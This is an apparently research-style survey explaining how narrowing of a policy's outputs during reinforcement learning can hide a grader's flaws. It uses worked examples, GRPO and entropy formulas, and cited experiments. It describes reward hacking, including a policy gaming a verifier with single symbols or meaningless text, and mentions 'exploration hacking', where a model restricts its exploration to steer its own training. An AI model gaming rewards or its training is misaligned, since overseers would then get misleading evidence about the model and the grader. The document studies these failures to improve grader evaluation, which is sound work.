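# Policy diversity collapse as a confound in judging grader robustness

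## How a grader is tested by the policy trained against it

In reinforcement learning, a model generates outputs, a scoring procedure rates each one, and an update makes highly rated outputs more likely. Developers of large language models use it after the initial training on text to improve a model's mathematics, programming or conversation. The score is nearly always a stand-in for what the developers want, so a model can learn to produce outputs that score highly but fail at the real task, which researchers call reward hacking.

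A grader can look robust over a long training run and still be flawed. If some worthless kind of output earns reward, training should make it more common, which makes the flaw easier to notice. But policies in training often settle on a few kinds of output, a narrowing that researchers call diversity collapse or mode collapse. A narrowed policy may no longer produce the outputs that would earn undeserved reward, and the run then contains hardly a trace of the grader's remaining flaws.

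### Policy, grader and gold label

The policy is the model being trained. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing an action in a given state. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that for a language model, the prompt is the state and the response is the action. The policy is therefore a probability distribution, π(y | x), which gives the probability that the model answers prompt x with output y. Two policies can have the same set of possible outputs and still differ greatly in how often they produce each one.

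The grader is whatever scores the policy's outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it is a reward model, which is fitted to annotators' choices between pairs of responses to the same prompt and assigns a number to any new response. Where a task has checkable answers, developers use verifiers instead. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, sorts verifiers by method. Some extract the final answer and compare it with a reference, some run the response (for example, a program against a set of tests), and some are language models that judge the response. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the grader gives a reward of 1 to responses it accepts and 0 to those it rejects.

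A gold label is a trusted judgment of whether an output is correct, and the policy does not train on it. In mathematics, such labels can be easy to get. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, train policies against language-model judges, while a rule-based checker hidden from the policy compares the final boxed answer with the reference. Open-ended medical and scientific questions can't be checked by such a rule, so Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a panel of three stronger language models from different families. They use the panel only for evaluation and describe it as a stronger reference, not as ground truth. Even with a perfect checker, somebody has to decide what "correct" covers. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the aim is valid reasoning, a right answer reached through faulty steps counts as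 wrong.

An accepted error is an output that the grader rewards although the gold label marks it as wrong. A typical example is a program that passes the available tests but fails on inputs they omit. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) call such outputs hacks in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), though the definition does not require anything devious. Graders also reject correct outputs, which can slow or distort learning. The calculations below exclude these rejections because they do not reward wrong answers.

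Moya and colleagues also observe that, with a fixed grader, the possible outputs for any prompt fall into three fixed groups: correct outputs that the grader accepts, wrong outputs that it accepts, and outputs that it rejects. Training changes only how often the policy draws from each group, not which group an output belongs to.

### One training step

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used training algorithm that first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each prompt the policy samples a group of outputs, and the grader scores every one. The algorithm then converts each score rᵢ into an advantage, which measures how the output did relative to its own group:

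Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Outputs that score above the group average become more likely, and those below it less likely (*COPO*, 2025). One term limits how far a single step can change an output's probability, and another penalizes drift from a reference policy. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second model, usually about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes steps of 32 questions with 16 outputs each, or 512 graded outputs per update.

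Suppose the grader accepts two outputs in a group of eight, one correct and one by mistake. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted output gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. The algorithm reinforces the mistake exactly as strongly as the correct answer, because the grader gave both the same score.

If the grader gives all eight outputs the same score, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no learning signal. According to *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026), advantages vanish and learning stagnates when the sampled outputs are homogeneous.

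A training run therefore also tests the grader, but only on outputs the policy samples. Even if the grader would accept a flawed output every time, this has no effect on the updates or the logs unless the policy samples that output. The reward a flaw attracts depends on how often the policy produces the relevant kind of output and how readily the grader accepts it. Lyu and colleagues call the product of the two "exposure".

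### The on-policy error rate

The natural summary of how a grader is doing during training is the share of the current policy's outputs that are accepted errors. This is the on-policy error rate. For one prompt x, a policy π and a grader g,

E(π, g) = Σ π(y | x) · h(x, y), summed over all outputs y,

where h(x, y) is 1 if g accepts y and the gold label says y is wrong, and 0 otherwise. The rate for a whole task is the average over its prompts. In practice researchers estimate it from samples. In the experiments of Lyu and colleagues the policy answers 100 evaluation problems twice every ten steps, and for each suspicious pattern they count the outputs that show it, are wrong by the gold checker and win the judge's acceptance.

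Rates with other denominators can behave differently. For example, the share of accepted outputs that are errors can fall even as the policy produces accepted errors more often. Suppose accepted errors rise from 10% to 15% of all outputs while correct accepted outputs rise from 10% to 60%. The share of errors among accepted outputs then falls from 50% to 20%. Moya and colleagues aim their correction method at the overall probability of accepted errors for this reason.

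The sum can fall because of a change in either h or π. Fixing a flaw in the grader changes h from 1 to 0 for some outputs. Changing the policy changes π, which can lower the sum even if h stays the same for every output.

Suppose a prompt has ten possible kinds of output. The grader wrongly accepts two of them, and its verdict matches the gold label on the other eight. A policy that puts 10% of its probability on each kind has an on-policy error rate of 20%. Training then shifts the policy until 98% of its probability is on two of the correctly graded kinds and 0.25% is on each of the remaining eight, which include the two the grader wrongly accepts. The error rate falls to 2 × 0.25%, or 0.5%, even though the grader has not changed.

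Repairing one of the grader's two flaws is a real improvement, and with the even policy it gives a rate of 10%. Ranking graders by this rate would put the unrepaired grader ahead of the half-repaired one by a factor of twenty.

| | Even policy | Narrow policy |
|---|---|---|
| Two flaws | 20% | 0.5% |
| One flaw repaired | 10% | 0.25% |

The right-hand column also shows that a repair is hard to detect once the policy has narrowed. Removing half of the grader's flaws lowers the rate from 0.5% to 0.25%, a difference that a modest sample will not detect. Someone who gold-labels 200 independent outputs of the narrow policy has about a 37% chance of finding no accepted error even with both flaws in place.

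Things get more awkward when the policy and the grader both change, as they do in some training schemes. Suppose a run starts in the top left cell of the table and ends in the bottom right, so that the rate drops by 19.75 percentage points. One way to divide the credit is

E(π₁, g₁) − E(π₀, g₀) = Σ (π₁ − π₀) · h₀ + Σ π₁ · (h₁ − h₀),

where the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the start and the end. This charges 19.5 points to the policy's movement and 0.25 to the repair. Apply the repair before moving the policy, however, and the same drop splits into 10 points for the repair and 9.75 for the policy. Both sums are correct. The rate alone cannot settle how much the grader improved, because the size of the improvement depends on which policy supplies the outputs.

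### What the confound is

A confound is something that varies along with the suspected cause and also affects the outcome, so an observer may credit the cause with an effect it did not have. Here the outcome is a low or falling on-policy error rate, which we can call apparent robustness whatever its cause. The suspected cause is a sound grader, and the confound is a shift in the policy's probabilities away from the outputs the grader gets wrong.

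With a frozen grader and an unchanged set of prompts, a real fall in the rate can only come from the policy. The grader still has the same flaws, so the fall does not show that it "held up" over the run, even if the policy has improved. A policy that learns to solve the problems makes fewer errors of every kind, including those the grader accepts, while a policy that narrows may stop making some kinds of error that it is still capable of making. The two often happen together. If the favored kinds in the example are correct answers, the policy has learned the task and has also nearly stopped testing the grader.

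### Three claims about soundness

Whether this narrowing matters depends on the claim being made about the grader. The most modest claim is that the grader is sound on this policy's outputs. The on-policy error rate measures that even after the policy has narrowed. In the example, a rate of 0.5% means that one output in 200 is an error the grader accepted. A low rate is good news for anyone who plans to use the policy as it stands on similar prompts.

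A larger claim is that the grader is sound on the outputs of other plausible policies, such as the same model trained from another random seed, a later checkpoint of the same run, the same policy sampled with more randomness, or a successor trained against the same grader. Anyone who plans to reuse a grader needs this claim to hold, and one policy's error rate does not establish it. The grader that had an error rate of 0.5% in the earlier example would have an error rate of 98% on a policy that put 98% of its probability on the two flawed kinds. Liu and colleagues point out that a reward model that predicts well on the distribution of outputs that supplied its training data is not guaranteed to behave well on the distribution that an optimized policy produces. The same reasoning applies between one trained policy and another.

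Soundness on all outputs is much more demanding, since it requires that the grader never accept a wrong output. If it accepts even one for some prompt, a policy that always produced that output would have an error rate of 100% on that prompt. Sampling can refute this kind of soundness but cannot establish it over all possible texts. Formal proof checkers come closest, but Gupta and Joshi note that the core of one such checker, Lean, certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not express the intended problem.

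One theoretical reason to keep these claims separate is that whether a proxy reward is hackable depends on the set of policies considered. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if the set contains two policies such that switching from one to the other raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Because this definition concerns the ranking of whole policies, a grader can make individual errors and still be unhackable. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the two rooms. This is the only such pair among the eight possible cleaning plans, so removing the "bedroom and kitchen only" plan makes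 the same proxy unhackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that every finite set of policies admits some nontrivial unhackable pair of rewards. Over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it is constant, the true reward is constant, or the two rank all policies identically.

### Why a quiet run is persuasive

Co-training updates the policy and the grader in turn or together, each on data that the other helps produce. *Cooper* (2025) updates a reward model while using it to train the policy. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), the grader includes a discriminator, a model that learns to tell the current policy's outputs from human demonstrations and changes as the policy does.

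A run is quiet if monitoring finds few accepted errors. There are sensible reasons to trust the grader after such a run. Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 512 outputs per step, or about 5.3 million graded outputs, all from a policy that training constantly pushed toward whatever earned reward. Few deliberate audits could test the grader that many times, and training produces these outputs anyway. It also produces the reward curve, whereas gold labels require additional money or expert time. However, Moya and colleagues prove that the training record alone cannot reveal accepted errors.

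Co-training makes the inference even more tempting, because developers update the grader to remove its flaws and would expect the error rate to fall if the updates worked. Some schemes also use no outside labels. *CoVerRL* (2026), for example, describes a loop in which one model serves as both generator and verifier and improves in both roles.

The weak point is the assumption that many samples amount to many different tests. A policy concentrated on a few kinds of output mostly tests the grader on the same few cases, and 5.3 million samples will probably miss any kind of output that the policy produces only once in a hundred million.

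## Why reinforcement learning narrows a policy's outputs, and what slows it

A policy's outputs can narrow even when the grader gives every correct output the same reward. On-policy training uses examples sampled from the policy itself, so it reinforces an already common output more often than an equally good but rare one.

### How equal rewards lead to unequal probabilities

Suppose a prompt has two correct approaches, A and B, and a wrong one. At the start, the policy picks A 30% of the time, B 20% and the wrong approach 50%. The grader gives A and B a reward of 1 and the wrong approach 0. The average reward is 0.5, so A and B each have an advantage of +0.5 and the wrong approach has −0.5.

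A language model computes a raw score for each option, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating and normalizing them. In the simplest training rule, which Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, analyze, the expected change in an option's logit is

learning rate × probability × advantage.

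A's logit therefore rises by 0.15 times the learning rate and B's by only 0.10. A is no better than B, and gains more only because it appeared in more of the samples. The update widens A's lead, so A also takes a larger share of the next batch. If training follows these expected updates in small steps until the wrong approach is down to 1%, A ends with about 82% and B with about 17%, and the ratio of A to B has grown from 1.5 to nearly 5. Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes how fast the policy reaches this split but not the split itself.

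Small samples often miss rare outputs. If the policy draws eight outputs per prompt, a correct approach with a probability of 2% is absent from about 85% of the groups. When an approach is absent, it is not rewarded and its probability usually falls, because probabilities sum to one and raising those of the sampled successes lowers many of the others. An error the grader would accept can lose probability to a correct answer in the same way.

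Much of a long run consists of this kind of sharpening. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained for 20 passes over about 7,500 problems, with eight outputs per problem. Problems on which at least seven of the eight outputs were correct made up 16.0% of the training weight at first and 64.3% later. After the fifth pass, success on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while accuracy on held-out problems stayed at around 72%. The policy became more reliable on problems it could already solve, and Chen and colleagues argue that the extra updates mostly narrowed its choice among correct solutions.

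### Entropy collapse

Researchers often track the narrowing with entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. For options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. It is zero when one option has all the probability and largest when all options are equally likely. Policy entropy is the average entropy of the next-token distributions over the policy's own outputs. Cui and colleagues found that in runs without entropy control, policy entropy dropped sharply in the early steps and then kept falling toward zero.

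Their explanation is a formula for the change in entropy over one small update:

ΔH ≈ −η · Cov( log π(a | s), π(a | s) · A(s, a) ),

where s is the text so far, a is a possible next token, A is its advantage and η is the learning rate. The covariance is positive when tokens the policy already favors also tend to have higher advantages, and entropy then falls. Rewarding a rare token has the opposite effect because it moves probability toward a thin part of the distribution. In the example with approaches A and B, entropy starts at 1.03, rises a little while the most likely option is the wrong one, and ends at 0.51.

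The derivation assumes that every token in every context has its own adjustable logit. Real networks share parameters, so the formula is only an approximation. It held up well when Cui and colleagues measured both sides of it during a run on Qwen2.5-7B. The covariance stayed positive throughout, its curve resembled that of the entropy loss, and it was larger on easy prompts than on hard ones. A small fraction of tokens accounted for much of the covariance. At the first step, the average over all tokens was 0.003, while the top 0.02% averaged 5.654.

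Cui and colleagues also found a regular relation between entropy and accuracy:

R = −a · exp(H) + b,

where R is accuracy on validation problems, and a and b are constants fitted to each combination of model and training data. The constant a sets how much accuracy the policy gains as entropy falls. When entropy reaches zero the formula gives R = b − a, which they interpret as a ceiling. Their experiments covered 11 models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming tasks. Replacing GRPO with either of two other algorithms, RLOO and PRIME, did not alter the curve for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 update steps. Using only the first 36 steps of the Qwen2.5 runs, the formula predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of 0.9 percentage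 points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming.

Cui and colleagues' law is best understood as a description of runs in which entropy is not controlled. Its good fit does not establish that a model must lose entropy to gain accuracy, since both could change together simply because training is under way. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* by holding entropy near its starting level. Accuracy on a set of competition problems kept rising and passed that of the run whose entropy had collapsed. The correlation between entropy and accuracy also varied by task, from −0.89 on a programming benchmark to +0.63 on an instruction-following benchmark. Cui and colleagues themselves say that the law may not be universal, because work with other starting models or with off-policy data has found different patterns.

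Jin and colleagues also traced most of the collapse to tokens with positive advantages. When a sampled token has a positive advantage, the update raises its probability and lowers that of every other token. Likely tokens are sampled most, so they gain most. A negative advantage moves probability from the sampled token to the others, which tends to flatten the distribution. To check this, they trained one policy only on tokens with advantages of zero or more and another only on those with advantages of zero or less. The first ended with an entropy of 0.015, close to the 0.018 of ordinary GRPO, and the second with 0.884, but their average accuracy on mathematics was almost the same, at 42.3% and 42.7%.

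Engineering choices also affect how much a policy narrows. Training systems often make several updates from one batch of samples to save computation. In the experiments of Jin and colleagues, GRPO ended with an entropy of 0.118 with one update per batch and 0.018 with four. Less varied training problems generally led to lower entropy too. A model might also deliberately restrict its exploration to influence the outcome of its training. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) call this exploration hacking in *Exploration Hacking*.

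### What trained policies stop producing

Evidence that reinforcement learning reduces variety predates the current reasoning models. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. One only learned to imitate reference summaries (supervised fine-tuning), and the other also went through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from each version. The RLHF version's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the supervised version's. A third measure, based on how often sentences contradict or imply each other, showed no meaningful difference.

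RLHF summaries of different posts also resembled each other more than the supervised model's did, though this effect was smaller. In initial tests on general instructions, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference, perhaps because their measures suit short texts. When they strengthened the penalty that keeps the policy close to the supervised model, the summaries of each post became less varied, although one might expect this change to restore variety.

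Work on mathematics and programming usually relies on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With a large k, it indicates which problems a policy can solve at all, even if rarely. In the 20-pass run of Chen and colleagues, pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between passes 5 and 20, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. A problem that the policy solves in one of every eight attempts has a pass@256 of almost 1. More training on that problem can barely raise its pass@256, but each update can still concentrate the policy on fewer outputs and make it lose solutions to other problems.

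Researchers disagree about whether training can add to the base model's repertoire or only select from it. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Invisible Leash?* that current methods mostly select. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so no answer is strictly out of reach. They therefore define a model's "empirical support" as the correct answers whose probability exceeds a small threshold ε, chosen so that a realistic number of samples would find them. Training on the policy's own samples can reinforce only what it samples. If a correct answer has a 1 in 100,000 probability and the policy attempts the problem 320 times during training, the chance of sampling that answer even once is about 0.3%.

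Their counts fit the argument. They compared a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, with the model it was trained from, allowing up to thousands of attempts per problem. Both models found 2,388 of the correct answers, the starting model alone found 175, and the trained model alone found 48. Larger models lost far fewer answers, and one 14-billion-parameter model lost 23 and gained 8. On a 2024 mathematics competition with 30 problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter starting model solved 93.3% within 8,192 attempts and a ProRL version solved 83.3%, a difference of three problems.

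In another comparison, Wu and colleagues trained the same base model on the same problems with supervised fine-tuning and with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On a set of olympiad problems, supervised fine-tuning gained 49 answers and lost 25, while DAPO gained 25 and lost 61. Supervised training copies worked solutions, so it can teach the policy solutions it would not have sampled by itself.

Chen and colleagues present evidence against a strict limit. Some problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary training, although a larger number of others stopped being solved, so a falling total can hide real gains. When they restricted updates to problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. The base model may still have been capable of some of the new solutions, because a model with a 1% success rate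 on a problem fails 256 attempts in a row about 8% of the time. Wu and colleagues found that most of their rare gains came from combining skills the base model already had, or from learning the required answer format. The evidence supports the view that training strongly favors what the base model already does, with some exceptions. If this also holds for wrong outputs, a policy trained from one base model may be unable to exploit a grader's flaw that a policy trained from another can exploit easily.

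Token entropy can miss this kind of change. In one ProRL model, average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 during training, while the entropy of the final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. Each problem has one right answer, so part of the fall in answer entropy comes from accuracy rising from 54.5% to 65.4%.

### Abandoned routes that still work

A policy may stop producing a kind of solution because it can no longer complete solutions of that kind or because it no longer starts them. Pass@k cannot distinguish these two causes. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, distinguished them using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers arithmetically to reach a target, using each number exactly once. With 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, for example, some solutions begin by multiplying 4 by something. A program can list every solution, so the researchers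 knew exactly which ones a policy failed to produce.

They sorted the solutions by their first number and first operation, which they call the entrance. The probability of solving a puzzle through a given entrance is then

P(choose the entrance) × P(complete a valid solution, given the entrance).

Zhou and Li trained Qwen2.5-3B with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and analyzed public checkpoints from a GRPO run on a related model. They sampled 320 outputs for each held-out puzzle, using 150 puzzles for the PPO run and 135 for the GRPO run. Solution coverage is the share of all valid solutions that appeared at least once.

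| Saved model | Correct on one attempt | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, before training | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 26.8% |

The 67% loss of coverage is the drop between step 50 and step 275 of the PPO run. The untrained model had even lower coverage than the final one, because fewer than 3% of its outputs followed the required format. Training first taught the policy the format and then narrowed its solutions. Coverage also fell, from 56.4% to 28.6%, on 58 puzzles that the policy solved at both steps, so the narrowing was not limited to puzzles it had stopped solving.

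To find where the loss occurred, Zhou and Li fed valid solutions to an early and a late version of each policy and compared the probabilities the two versions assigned to each token. In the PPO run, tokens before the first operation had become about 90 times less likely on average, and later tokens about 1.3 times less likely. Zhou and Li report these shifts in log probability, where the shift was 16 times larger before the first operation than for later tokens. In the GRPO run, it was 11 times larger.

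They then supplied the entrance themselves, using a prefix such as "Let me try: 4 *" and leaving the policy to finish the calculation. With a neutral prefix that named no operation, the final PPO policy solved a puzzle through a designated entrance 1.8% of the time. Supplying the entrance raised this to 21.2%, well above a reference rate of 7.0% that they calculated by enumerating the possible continuations. The rate with the entrance supplied had been 11.3% at step 50, so the policy had become better at finishing these routes even though it had largely stopped starting them on its own. The GRPO policy showed a smaller effect, from 10.4% without the entrance to 18.8% with it.

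The clearest evidence comes from 28 entrances that the PPO policy used at step 50 but never used in 320 attempts at step 275. When given these entrances, the step-275 policy completed 52.9% of its attempts, compared with 47.5% for the step-50 policy. With so few entrances, the difference is within the margin of error, but there is no sign that the later policy had lost the ability.

The policy may still have given some probability to an entrance described as "never used". An entrance with a probability just under 1% could fail to appear in 320 attempts. The sampling procedure also kept only the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability, so it could exclude a rare entrance entirely. However, Zhou and Li found the same loss of coverage under other sampling settings.

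This division between starting and finishing explains how suppressed behavior can return. Suppose a policy finishes a route half the time once it starts, but starts it only once in 10,000 attempts. The route then appears about once in 20,000 outputs. If the chance of starting rises to 10%, the route appears in one output in 20, even though the policy has learned nothing new about the later steps. This could happen because of a prompt that contains a partial solution, a different sampling temperature, or a later stage of training that rewards other things.

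A kind of output that is wrong but rewarded may stay dormant in the same way, though this is an inference, because the study followed correct solutions. If it can, the old errors may return as soon as their openings become likely, even if the grader looked sound at the end of a run.

Longer problems show a similar pattern. For two benchmarks of written mathematics problems, Zhou and Li collected first calculations that the base model had used but the trained policy had not. Given these openings, the trained policy reached a correct answer 85.0% of the time on the easier benchmark and 71.3% on the harder one. However, these problems require many steps after the opening, so the policy has more chances to go wrong after a good start.

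Narrowing also depends on the training recipe. Zhou and Li fine-tuned a model on several listed solutions per Countdown puzzle. It reached 70.9% coverage and 33.3% accuracy, while the late GRPO policy reached 26.8% coverage and 42.9% accuracy. In the OLMo-3 series, whose developers used supervised and preference training before reinforcement learning, accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 44.7% to 61.3%, while the entropy of the first calculation fell only from 1.19 to 1.14. OLMo-3 differs from the Qwen models in many other ways, so it is unclear from this comparison which part of its recipe preserved the variety.

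### What slows the narrowing

The oldest remedy adds the policy's entropy, multiplied by a coefficient, to the training objective, so that training rewards randomness. Cui and colleagues found the coefficient hard to set: 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, 0.01 made entropy explode, and 0.005 kept entropy stable but did not beat the other runs. A penalty for drifting from a reference model also stabilized entropy, but it reduced accuracy. Jin and colleagues used an adaptive version of the entropy bonus, which applies only when entropy is below a target and adjusts the coefficient during training.

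Asymmetric clipping lets a rare token's probability rise further. PPO and GRPO compare each token's new probability with its probability when the policy generated the sample, and they stop reinforcing the change once the ratio leaves a set range, usually 0.8 to 1.2. A rewarded token at 1% therefore gets no further push after reaching 1.2%, while one at 80% can climb to 96%. DAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28 to give rare rewarded tokens more room to grow, and keeps the lower limit unchanged so that unrewarded tokens don't fall faster.

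The effect can depend on how the software rounds numbers. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) prove that BF16, a common 16-bit format, biases the measured ratio upward. Rewarded tokens then reach the upper limit too early and unrewarded ones reach the lower limit too late, which is the reverse of what DAPO intends. In one of their settings, DAPO's entropy collapsed at first but rose once they corrected the rounding and switched to a more precise format. They suggest that some earlier reports of entropy collapse may have been artifacts of numerical precision.

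Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, both from Cui and colleagues, act on the few tokens with extreme covariance. They calculate each token's covariance by multiplying its log-probability's difference from the batch average by its advantage's difference from the batch average. Clip-Cov picks a random 0.02% of tokens from those with high covariance and removes them from the update. KL-Cov keeps the tokens with the highest covariance in the update but adds a penalty for moving away from the policy that generated the samples. When GRPO's entropy had leveled off, KL-Cov's was more than ten times higher. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was 38.6% with GRPO, 40.4% with Clip-Cov and 40.6% with KL-Cov for a 7-billion-parameter model, and 45.8%, 50.3% and 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

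Jin and colleagues compared several of these methods on one 7-billion-parameter model, with four updates per batch. They also tested their own method, positive-advantage reweighting, which lowers the weight of positive-advantage tokens whenever entropy falls below a target. The accuracy figures below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Final entropy | Accuracy on one attempt | Pass@64 |
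|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Asymmetric clipping | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% |
| Positive-advantage reweighting | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% |

Entropy differs by a factor of up to 30, while accuracy differs by about two points. Pass@64 improves by two to five points, so the additional randomness recovers some solutions, though far fewer than one might expect from the difference in entropy. GRPO with a single update per batch reached 74.4% on pass@64 without any special method. Even the collapsed GRPO run finished above the untrained model's 68.4%, so low entropy need not mean that a policy solves fewer problems than it did before training.

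REPO and ADAPO, from Petrenko and colleagues, steer entropy toward its initial value. REPO replaces the advantage A with

A′ = A − β · (log π(a | s) − average log-probability),

which takes credit away from likely tokens and gives it to rare ones. In the version used for most of their experiments, β grows with the size of the advantage, so a rare rewarded token gets a larger push and a rare unrewarded one a smaller penalty. A controller doubles the strength of the correction when entropy is below its initial level and halves it when entropy is above. ADAPO instead adjusts DAPO's upper clipping limit between 1.2 and 1.32.

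Policies trained with GRPO lost nearly 90% of their entropy on competition mathematics and on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks that require software tools. REPO and ADAPO kept entropy steady and scored higher than GRPO and DAPO, the methods they modify. Policies trained with GRPO on one of the two tasks later learned the other poorly, while those trained with DAPO or REPO kept exploring. But the best AppWorld scores came from RLOO, which made one update per batch with corrected arithmetic and had no explicit entropy control.

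A simpler approach is to make fewer updates. Chen and colleagues found that stopping one of their runs after 5 passes instead of 20 raised pass@256 on a difficult benchmark from 77.9% to 79.4%, compared with 80.9% for the base model. Their method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, skips problems the policy already solves and concentrates on those with few or no successes. It matched or exceeded the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks, with some loss of single-attempt accuracy.

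Training methods aside, some variety can also be recovered afterward. Zhou and Li averaged some of the final Countdown policy's later layers with the same layers from step 50. In a test on 100 puzzles with 64 attempts each, this raised coverage from 11.1% to 15.2% with no loss of accuracy. Taking half of the attempts from the step-50 policy and half from the final one raised coverage to 21.1%, but accuracy fell from 27.8% to 16.1%. Asking the policy to use a different method added only 1.4 percentage points of coverage, and raising the sampling temperature added 1.6. Someone looking for a grader's flaws may therefore get little variety by prompting a narrowed policy for it.

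None of these experiments measured whether the added variety exposed more wrong answers that the grader accepted. They measured accuracy, pass@k, entropy and solution coverage on tasks with checkable answers, which Cui and colleagues chose specifically to avoid reward hacking. Chen and colleagues did examine the opposite error, in which automatic scoring rejects correct answers because of their format.

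A more varied policy would plausibly test a grader more widely, but the size of the effect is unknown. Higher token entropy may only vary the wording of the same few solutions. Methods that favor rare rewarded tokens would reinforce rare correct answers and also rare wrong answers that the grader accepts, so a flaw in the grader might become both easier to find and more heavily exploited.

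## How a flaw goes unexploited when the policy rarely produces it

A grader that readily accepts nonsense can still go unexploited during a training run because the policy rarely produces that nonsense. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found such a case in *From Accuracy to Robustness* when comparing graders for mathematics. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter base model against several graders. In two of these, fixed rules checked each answer first, and a small language model rechecked any answer the rules rejected. One grader used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as released. The other used a version they had fine-tuned for verification, which raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 on labeled answers.

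The grader with the better test scores failed. After about 450 iterations its rewards rose sharply, but the gold labels, which GPT-4o supplied, showed no matching improvement and later a steep decline. The policy had begun to answer with a single symbol or long, meaningless text. This did not happen when the original model was the grader. Huang and colleagues then tested the graders outside training by giving them worthless answers to 471 problems, a method called static probing.

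| Language model in the grader | Accepted empty symbols | Accepted meaningless text | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.6% | 20.8% | No exploitation |
| Fine-tuned | 29.5% | 10.6% | Exploitation from about iteration 450 |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2% | 0.0% | No exploitation |

The original model accepted meaningless text about twice as often as the fine-tuned one, but only the fine-tuned model received much of it to grade during training. The third model, xVerify, gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of the gold labels for the whole run. Training therefore showed no sign of exploitation with either the original model or xVerify, although the original model accepted a fifth of the nonsense that the researchers showed it and xVerify accepted almost none.

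Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were not strong enough to exploit the original model. A more specific explanation is that the policies rarely produced the outputs that model would have wrongly accepted.

### Exposure

Suppose we sort wrong outputs into kinds. The propensity pₖ is how often the policy produces kind k, and the false-positive rate fₖ is how often the grader accepts it. If each training step grades N outputs, the exposure of kind k, counted as the expected number of rewarded exploits per step, is

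xₖ = N · pₖ · fₖ.

The exposures for all kinds of wrong output add up to N times the on-policy error rate, so each grader flaw's exposure is proportional to its share of that rate.

At each step, Lyu and colleagues graded 8 outputs for each of 32 prompts, or 256 in total. At that rate, a kind of output that the grader accepts 90% of the time and the policy produces once in 10,000 outputs would have an exposure of 0.023, or about one rewarded exploit every 43 steps. A second kind that the grader accepts only 5% of the time, but that makes up 5% of the outputs, would have an exposure of 0.64. It would receive about 28 times as many rewards, even though it would rank far below the first in a static probe.

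Exposure also roughly predicts when an exploit will spread. If the exploit needs about R rewarded examples first, and the starting rate roughly holds, it will spread after about R / x steps. Halving the propensity doubles that time, and a run that ends sooner shows no exploitation.

### A test with seeded exploits

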